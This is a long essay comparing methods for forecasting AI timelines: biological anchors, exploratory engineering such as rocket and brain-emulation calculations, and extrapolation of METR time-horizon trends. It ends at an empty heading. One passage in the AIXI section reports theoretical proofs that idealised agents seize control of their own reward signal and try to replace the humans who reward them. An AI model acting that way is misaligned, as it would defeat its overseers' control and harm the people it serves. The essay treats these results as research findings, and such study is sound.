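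He also noted that Cotra's median was about thirty years away. According to a joking rule credited to the writer Charles Platt, AI forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. The coincidence is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of any particular error in her work.

The argument about knowledge has held up well. Cotra's worst input was the one that measured knowledge, and her dates now look too late, as Yudkowsky expected. The 20-watt comparison is less convincing. AI's ability has risen with the computing used in training, regularly enough for researchers to fit a formula to it. Electric power has no comparable relationship with ability, except through the computing it powers. Computation is therefore a much better basis than watts for comparing brains and machines, even if the conversion between brain and machine computation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

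Yudkowsky suspected that if developers scaled up the GPT design to Cotra's brain size, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for a future GPT-4. Models went far beyond GPT-4 long before they reached that size. This is an imperfect test of his guess, because he was talking about the exact design and training methods of 2021, and developers have since added training in step-by-step reasoning. But Alexander doesn't count that addition as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky was predicting, and the steady improvement since then supports Alexander's view.

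### Bounds instead of a best guess

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had conceded many of these weaknesses shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and he later defended the method against it on the same grounds. He doubted that developers would build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He also accepted that they might run into other obstacles, such as finding good training data for the hardest tasks. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky therefore used it to decide which probabilities were reasonable:

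| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

According to Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers will be able to afford nearly the largest training run that could conceivably be needed, and they will have had forty years to work on the obstacles other than computation. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

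Yudkowsky's essay discusses this defence in an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, which asks whether its estimate is at least a soft upper bound on the computing required. Yudkowsky answers that it is one only if a brain-sized network of that design would work at all, which he doubts. His opponent replies that he then can't also call the estimate predictably too high, since the true requirement might be even higher. He accepts the point, and says that the method reveals very little about dates and that he has separate reasons for expecting AI sooner than Cotra did.

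This supports only half of Karnofsky's view. If some method will work at a known cost, AI becomes likely once developers can afford it, so very low probabilities for later years are hard to defend. But an upper bound on cost can't justify an upper limit on probability, because someone may find a cheaper method at any time. Karnofsky's 50% limit for 2036 rests on his judgement that too many uncertain things would have to go right by then, and that limit now looks like the weakest part of his table. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, which may be wrong but is no longer easy to dismiss.

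His lower limits are more credible, though they still depend on having a method that works. In 2020 it was a conjecture that a brain-sized network could do what people do, and six years of larger models have made this more plausible without proving it. Evolution did produce brains, but the estimate of its compute, 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, is so high that it barely helps in deciding whether to expect human-level AI in 2027 or 2057.

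## Working out a design before it can be built

The amount of computation the brain does suggests that some machine could do what people do, but it doesn't show how to build one. When the relevant science is mature, people can sometimes work out a design long before they can build it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his designs of molecular machines, named this "exploratory engineering".

In *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, Drexler observes that expectations about future technology come partly from extending trends, partly from an unstated assumption that little will change, and partly from the goals of established research groups. In 1903, none of these gave reason to expect spaceflight. No rocket had come near orbit, so forecasters had no trend to extend, and the case for spaceflight rested on physics.

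### Designing for certainty

An ordinary engineer designs products that a factory can make now and that can compete with what is already on sale. This often means keeping safety margins small to save money, and sometimes relying on effects that tests show to work but nobody fully understands. An exploratory engineer's design cannot be built yet, so there is nothing to test. Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, therefore recommend simple designs, large margins, and only well-understood materials and physics. If a calculation of a beam's strength could be wrong by a factor of three, the exploratory engineer might specify a beam ten times stronger than the load requires. The machine is then heavier than necessary, but the conclusion that it would work still holds if the calculation is wrong by that much.

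The result is a lower bound on what future machines can do. Drexler, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, calls the subject the "timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of human actions. We can't predict from physics whether anyone will build the machine, because that depends on money and politics.

Even so, the exercise can change an estimate of difficulty. Drexler and Pamlin point out that an engineer can design artificial proteins without being able to predict how natural ones fold, presumably because a designer can pick proteins that fold predictably. Scientists once assumed that prediction had to come first, but researchers were designing proteins while the general folding problem was still far from solved. Anyone who had counted that problem as part of the task would have greatly overestimated its difficulty.

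A design can also show that an approach is a dead end. In 1993 chemists described a molecule as an AND gate, a basic part of a computer, because its fluorescence responded to hydrogen and sodium ions together. But gates in a computer have to drive other gates, and this one took in ions and gave off light, so its output couldn't serve as another's input. Drexler and Pamlin report that in about 15 years of further research nobody connected two such devices. The molecules did make good sensors, and by 2008 a blood-analysis product that used them had sales of more than $50 million a year.

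### Which fuel can reach orbit

The best-known success of the method is older than its name. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that this was 41 years before any rocket reached space. His equation is

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Rearranging the equation gives m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v). Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, a slower exhaust makes the rocket much heavier at launch.

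A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance slow a rocket as it climbs, so it needs a Δv (the speed it would gain without those losses) of about 9.4 kilometres a second. The heat of the burning fuel limits the exhaust speed. If all the heat became motion, the exhaust speed in metres a second would be the square root of twice the joules released per kilogram. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 13.4 million joules per kilogram, which gives at most 5.2 kilometres a second. Gunpowder releases a little under 3 million, which gives at most 2.4.

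Real exhausts are slower because some of the heat stays in the gas. The Space Shuttle's hydrogen engines reached about 4.4 kilometres a second. Black-powder motors in model rockets reach only about 0.8, partly because more than half of what gunpowder produces when it burns is solid particles, which don't expand.

| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Launch mass per tonne reaching orbit |
|---|---|---|
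| Hydrogen and oxygen, theoretical limit | 5.2 | 6.1 tonnes |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, real engine | 4.4 | 8.5 tonnes |
| Gunpowder, theoretical limit | 2.4 | 50 tonnes |
| Gunpowder, real motor | 0.8 | 127,000 tonnes |

A gunpowder rocket would have to weigh more than the largest aircraft carrier to put one tonne into orbit, and that tonne would include the rocket's empty casing. Better workshops wouldn't have reduced that weight. A hydrogen rocket looks possible, but its tanks and engines also have to be counted in that tonne.

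Suppose the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fuel. A 100-tonne hydrogen rocket then carries 88 tonnes of fuel and 9 of tanks and engines, which leaves 3 tonnes for cargo. If poorer metalworking raises the weight of the tanks and engines to 15% of the fuel's, the rocket can't carry any cargo. A rocket with two stages that each supply half the speed, and that drops the first stage when it is empty, can carry 7.7 tonnes of cargo with the lighter tanks and engines and 6 tonnes with the heavier ones. An exploratory engineer would choose the two-stage design because it works even on the pessimistic assumption.

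In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler describes engineers reasoning much like this in the early twentieth century. They couldn't build large aerospace vehicles, but they could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures and were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

The calculation ruled out gunpowder more firmly than it ruled out solid fuel in general. Chemists later developed solid fuels with exhaust speeds of around 2.7 kilometres a second, and in 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone. A negative result covers only the materials the engineer considered, so it is less reliable than a positive result, which still holds if someone discovers a better option.

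Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in 1945. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals almost anywhere. Epoch AI estimates that Clarke's proposal came about 19 years before such a satellite existed. He was right that the idea was possible, but he overestimated what it would take. He imagined space stations with crews, while the satellites that engineers eventually launched were small and uncrewed.

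### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the most detailed attempt to apply the method to machine intelligence. It divides the task of copying a brain into scanning it, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom chose this goal partly because it is well defined, whereas in 2008 they saw no clear measure of how far AI was from success. Copying a brain also requires much less understanding than designing a mind, just as programmers can run an old video game on a new machine by imitating the old chip, without knowing how the game works.

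The cost depends on how much of the brain the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, and for most of them multiply the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 6, for example, has 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, each needing 1,000 operations to update, 10,000 times a second. That comes to 10²⁵ FLOP a second. They then use two trends in computer prices to find the first year in which $1 million would buy enough computing:

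| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, faster trend | Year, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each small piece of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | The same, plus proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
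| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The inputs listed for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, which would add four to six years. The larger uncertainty is which level an emulation needs. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4.

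Emulating a brain depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level below which the details can be ignored. A program depends on whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, so someone imitating a chip can ignore the exact voltages. If brains have a similar cut-off at the level of synapses, the model can leave out the molecules underneath. If they have no cut-off, the project may be impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom put scale separation at the top of their list of untested assumptions. They borrow the idea of such a list from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who thinks a design for an unbuilt technology deserves belief only if it comes with a list of its untested assumptions and experiments that would test them.

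The computing part of the roadmap has held up fairly well. With a budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million, the slower trend puts level 4 in about 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP a second in 2022. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations on large clusters that approach the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. It finds that the main hardware limits for mammal brains are now memory and the speed of communication between chips.

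By the roadmap's figures, level 4 needs about 8,000 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes and performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A thousand H100s could do the arithmetic, but storing the model would take 100,000.

Brain scanning has become far cheaper, and several complete maps of adult fruit fly brains now exist, but mapping a human brain would still be far too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of a nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and intricate and people still have to correct the computer's tracing.

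Modelling is the least advanced part of brain emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. By 2025, models of the worm reproduced particular behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues still treated a validated emulation as a goal. The worm is so small that neither scanning nor computing can be the obstacle. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds, and no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, so the range of levels it might require, from 4 to 6, has barely narrowed since 2007.

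Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely limits on large simulations. Their roadmap is more reliable about the parts that resemble existing industries than about the part that needs new science. But the slow progress is only weak evidence that the new science is very hard, because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

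The roadmap also estimates the requirements of only one route. Level 3 happens to need 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the same figure that Cotra and Erdil use for the brain's computing, and every more detailed level needs at least a thousand times as much. Copying a brain piece by piece can be much harder than building something else that does the same work. AI systems now do jobs that take skilled people a day, and their developers never tried to copy a brain that way.

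### Reasoning about an agent nobody can run

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) apply the idea to AI without any list of parts. They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI gives some probability to every computable way the universe could work, and more to the simpler ones. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the probability. AIXI updates these probabilities with each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

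No computer could run AIXI, because its definition requires infinite computation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore use related designs instead, which a computer could run in principle. A rough approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man.

Mathematicians can prove things about such agents before anyone builds one. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds will take control of their own reward signal if they can, like the rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with something that rewards it more reliably. Hibbard found a way to avoid the first problem, which requires the agent to have some advance knowledge of its environment and to judge outcomes by its own model of the world instead of by the reward signal.

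These proofs apply to any system that meets their assumptions, whatever its designers use to build it. They can't show that real AI systems will meet the assumptions, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that the models may never lead to useful designs. Engineers can use Tsiolkovsky's equation to calculate tonnes of fuel from an exhaust speed, but the definition of AIXI gives them no way to calculate the hours or dollars needed to reach a level of ability. At most, the proofs identify extra work, such as preventing reward-seeking agents from seizing their rewards if they tend to do so. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that this stretches Drexler's definition, and it seems closer to theoretical computer science than to engineering.

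### Giving the job to an AI workforce

In a July 2026 proposal, Epoch AI assumes that very good AI exists and asks how hard it would be for that AI to develop other technologies. Epoch AI is questioning the common claim that within a year or two of AI taking over AI research, the world will have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, and it cites a passage by Cotra as an example. It finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly, but thinks almost nobody has worked out whether very good AI could develop such technologies that fast.

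Under the proposal, the analyst first picks a technology and defines it exactly, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The analyst then makes assumptions about the AI workforce, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they think, and which machines they control. For example, the analyst might assume an AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100. Finally, the analyst estimates how long this workforce would take, or what resources it would use, and repeats the estimate with different assumptions.

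A hypothetical example shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose a technology needs a million years of expert work and a chain of 20 experiments, each of which takes six months and depends on the one before. If the work divides perfectly, a million AIs at human speed need one year for the thinking and ten for the experiments. At a hundred times human speed, the thinking takes less than four days, but the project still takes ten years. If these faster AIs can also skip 15 of the experiments, it takes two and a half years. In this example, the estimate depends much more on how many experiments the AIs can skip than on how fast they think.

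Epoch AI's main example of earlier work is a study of such probes by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. The study shows that physics allows such a project, but doesn't specify an AI workforce.

Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that does so, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

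Binder's series also covers the rest of the economy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including indirect inputs such as the steel in glass-making machines. If equipment takes 30 days to replace itself and all its output goes into making more equipment, the stock doubles about every 21 days. Binder starts from 2017 data on what US industries buy from each other. He assumes that robots and computers replace human labour, factories run at emergency rates, and equipment that exists only to serve workers disappears.

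Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. That is much slower than the solar system, which could double in weeks, but Binder stripped that design down to grow quickly, while the yearly figure is for something like the industries that exist now. A forecaster who wants a cautious estimate should start with the yearly figure. Even that assumes robots that can do essentially every job, and building them is itself a distant task. A comment above the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, makes the fair point that his analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

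One objection to this proposal is that nobody can model an AI much smarter than people. Epoch AI answers by assuming a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. As with gunpowder, a finding that the expert-level AIs could not do it is weaker evidence, because a smarter AI might find a method that the analyst missed.

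### What a good design leaves out

Epoch AI admits that it picked the rockets and satellites to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if failures were as easy to find. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's examples have the same fault, since people remember such calculations because they worked. One example is Richard Feynman's 1959 argument that physics allows an encyclopaedia to fit on the head of a pin. In 2007, scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

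Drexler's designs are a useful check on the method because they are probably its most thorough application and nobody chose them for having succeeded. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes factories that assemble products from individual molecules. Open Philanthropy lists the performance he derived, including computers that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt and production systems that double themselves in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Nobody has built such a factory in the 34 years since. A book review on Fourmilab describes a growing consensus during the 1990s that these systems would work if they existed, but that the path to them was unclear. This shows that a design can survive decades of criticism and still give little help in estimating the cost of the first working version, though it doesn't refute the designs.

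Showing that a design is feasible also doesn't establish when it will be built. A reader in 1903 couldn't have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that the first satellite was 54 years away. Drexler accepts this about his own work, and Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* reports his view that the time needed to reach these technologies is unknown. Pamlin was less careful in the preface to their joint work, where he expects the transformation within a generation, an estimate that isn't based on any of the engineering.

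The most damaging objection for difficulty estimates is that one unknown step can cost more than all the known ones. doc.surf's *Exploratory engineering* describes critics of nanotechnology who compare Drexler's expected "assembler breakthrough" to a cartoon in which a proof contains the step "then a miracle occurs". When a project has an unknown step, the detailed design gives only a minimum for the total cost, and Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform prior is a better guide to the total. If the known steps cost $10 billion and the unknown one costs between $100 million and $10 trillion, the prior gives a 60% chance that the unknown step costs more than all the others.

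Szabo's test in *Theoretical Applied Science* helps identify such cases in advance. He accepts simple designs with conservative margins that rest on mature science, and rejects predictions that depend on a new theory. His example of such a prediction was good long-range weather forecasting, because scientists in the 1960s had no theory that made it possible and more engineering wouldn't have produced one. By this test, Binder's solar panels are a good subject, and human-level AI was a poor one for most of its history because nobody had shown which learning method would work. Brain emulation falls in between, because it still needs a theory of which details of a neuron matter, though not a theory of intelligence.

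### Do futurists deserve any trust?

Epoch AI defends the method partly on the grounds that futurists' record is not so bad. Two studies from 2022 disagree about that record. The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil. He summarizes the result in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, saying that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Karnofsky looked at predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged that the record of futurists seemed fine.

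The two men studied different people, and vague predictions can be scored in different ways, so both could be right about their own samples. Luu's standard is more useful here because it includes the reasoning behind a prediction. A futurist who makes enough predictions will get some right by luck, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how many. A sceptic in 1903 could have checked the equation and the heat of burning hydrogen in Tsiolkovsky's argument without waiting for a launch.

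Neither study directly tests exploratory engineering, since most of the predictions were about what would happen, often by a certain date, rather than what was possible. Clarke's satellites would count as a success by either standard. Drexler's factories would fail a test of what engineers had built by 2026, though the designs may still be sound. A poor record like the one Luu found is good reason to distrust the dates people attach to designs, but much less reason to distrust the physics.

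## How far a trend can be extended

Physics can show that a machine is possible, but forecasters usually rely on trends to estimate when it will arrive, and they disagree about how far ahead a trend can be trusted. Erdil trusts trends for a few years and argues that beyond that, even the present rate of improvement is a poor guide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has extended trends much further, to AI that replaces human researchers. *AI 2027*, a scenario the group's members wrote in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

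### A score of zero has no slope

Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks in a benchmark. Its true success rate might be 1% or one in a million, since a score of zero fits both. If the logit of that rate rises by 1.5 a year, the model reaches 50% in about three years starting from 1%, or about nine starting from one in a million. The forecaster also has no past scores to show whether 1.5 a year is right.

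When forecasters have no benchmark trend to extend, they tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI. One of Erdil's examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how much progress towards human-level ability their field had made in 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers, he estimated that it would take another century or more to get there. If an expert answered 10%, for instance, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate.

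In their influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer has to specify what the computer should do in every situation. They concluded that computers would do best at tasks where people can define and measure success. Deep learning overturned the assumption, because a neural network can learn a task without anyone understanding the rules it uses. Part of the conclusion still holds, but now because reinforcement learning suits tasks with measurable success.

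Economists then began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines". This suited the systems of 2012 to 2019, most of which learned to predict labels from examples, but it didn't help in foreseeing the generative models that followed. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

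A 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu illustrates the problem. He estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from a study implying that language models could affect 20% of tasks, measured by their share of US wages. Another study, of computer vision, found that automation would be worth its cost on only 23% of the tasks it could do, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu assumed that labour costs on those tasks would fall by 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and 15% of 4.6% is 0.69%. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% saving into a 17.6% gain in productivity.

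Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a technology that is just a better language model. But the 20% is the share of tasks that language models could do at the start of the ten years. If AI could do 80% of tasks by the end, and automation were worth its cost on all of them, the same arithmetic would give 12%.

Erdil picked these examples because they failed, and he doesn't compare them with first-principles forecasts that also failed, such as Moravec's. Most of them aren't trend extrapolations. Acemoglu assumed AI's abilities would barely change, and Ng's table described the present. The examples are good evidence against assuming that future AI will do the same things as present AI, but much weaker evidence against extending a measured rate of improvement.

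Time horizons partly avoid the problem of zero scores. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI in 2035, because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough to challenge it. On METR's scale, a model with a 27-hour horizon and a slope β of 1 should solve slightly more than 1% of tasks that take people 2,000 hours. That is too few to measure in practice, but a forecaster can still count the doublings between 27 and 2,000 hours.

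### Errors in the slope compound

The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It compares the recent doubling time of 3.6 months with the seven months that METR first found for 2019 to 2025.

| Length of task in human time | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
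| One working year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |
| 1,200 working years | 16.4 | 59 months | 115 months |

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast date by nine months for a month-long task and by more than two and a half years for a ten-year task, from September 2029 to the middle of 2032. These dates are for a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, which adds seven to nine months to the forecast at the fast pace, or 14 to 18 months at the slow one.

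The doubling time may also change. In *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) considered a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the ten-year task is 23 months away, compared with 34 months at a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, it is 53 months away. In the accelerating version, even infinitely many doublings take only 36 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite within three years.

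Lifland gave this kind of acceleration a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%, while both gave a slowdown a 10% chance. Their main conceptual argument for acceleration was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. They admitted this might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

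The group's later, more complex model, the AI Futures Model, is just as sensitive to this choice. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls acceleration can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to see what drives the answer but doesn't settle whether doubling times will shrink.

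### Nobody knows how long the distant task is

So far the task's length has been given, but for a distant task forecasters have to guess it. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing to run 30 copies of the AI for every human engineer it employs, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

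Lifland first guessed that the AI would need a six-month horizon on real work, measured by how long the best people take. He then converted this to a horizon on METR's tasks, which give clearer feedback than real work and which METR timed using people who didn't know the code. This raised his median to ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He conceded that 1,200 years sounds high, but thought the gap between METR's tasks and real work might be that large.

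That interval spans 13.8 doublings, which take about 50 months at the fast pace, so the predicted wait ranges from 9 to 59 months. The choice between the two doubling times changes the predicted wait for the ten-year task by only 33 months.

This comparison depends on how uncertain the doubling time is. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for doubling times from 2.5 to nine months. Over the 9.5 doublings to a ten-year task, that range produces a spread of 62 months, more than the 50 months from uncertainty about the target. Later measurements have narrowed the range for the doubling time, but nobody has narrowed the range for the target in the same way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 as 104 to 158 days, which produces a spread of about 17 months over the same 9.5 doublings.

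The two co-authors' medians differ by a factor of about 80, or nearly two years of horizon growth at the fast pace. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. He noted that, by METR's own measure, the people it timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outdo people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

### Curves that agree about the past

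Forecasters also have to choose what kind of curve to extend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Horizons have no fixed maximum, so they estimated the curve's ceiling from the data. In the best fit, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The curve's average squared error was less than a tenth that of METR's exponential.

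That comparison favours the S-curve because it uses squared errors in the horizon itself, which depend almost entirely on the newest models. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold gives an error of 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% gives a squared error of 188. METR avoids this by fitting the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted, and that their more complex models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and say that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

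Later measurements have ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling when growth begins to slow. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for three leading models from around that time: an hour and 32 minutes for o3, an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. So the ceiling should be between three and five hours. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours, and by November the longest horizon was 27 hours.

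Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In the fit, growth starts to slow in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

By a rough calculation, METR's seven-month trend would have reached about seven hours that July. Reasoning would then have been about halfway to its ceiling, so the combined curve could at most roughly double, to 14 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is only moderate evidence against this limit, because it comes from a new set of tasks.

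Even with these curves ruled out, growth could still level off later. Four doublings before its growth begins to slow, an S-curve is only 6% below the exponential it started out following, and two doublings before, it is 20% below. The errors in individual horizons are much larger than these gaps, so the data can show that growth hasn't levelled off yet, but not that it won't a year from now.

The accelerating curve published with *AI 2027* was also too high. A commenter on tdo's post read it as giving an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but two months later Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

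Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the shape of the curve means much. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, people need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Recent models follow a nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index but an exponential curve when measured in hours. A forecaster can extend either trend, but neither shape is evidence that AI itself is speeding up.

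### Benchmarks plus gaps

Some forecasters who extrapolate benchmark trends accept that a trend won't reach a distant goal by itself. They extend it until the benchmark saturates, list the gaps that would remain between an AI at that level and the goal, and estimate how long each gap will take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic used this as their second method, and Lifland trusts it more than extending the time horizon trend alone.

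One forecast used five of the seven machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. The best AI score was then about 0.6, close to the 0.66 that a typical expert reached in eight hours. The forecast set saturation at 1.5, its estimate of what the very best person might average. A logistic curve fitted to the record scores reached that level during 2026. The highest possible score was a guess, but changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year.

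They then estimated the gaps. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates. All the figures are medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
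| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

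The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. A simulation drew a size for each gap from the forecaster's range, correlating the draws so that large gaps tended to occur together. It then shortened the calendar time, because AI that has closed some of the gaps should speed up work on the rest. The resulting median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

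Breaking the problem up shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch expected reaching the time horizon to take less time than the others did, but thought learning to work without feedback would take three to six times as long as they estimated. The individual estimates are still mostly guesswork. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed how much harder RE-Bench would be if the AI couldn't submit several attempts and keep the best, how small a part of the whole gap that was, and how much of the gap earlier progress would already have closed. He had a language model combine the three ranges and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

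Later evidence suggests that the feedback gap was at least as important as Lifland thought. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though models were by then doing day-long software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be about four times as long. At the fast pace, horizons take about eight months to grow by that fivefold difference.

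### A breakthrough that no list contains

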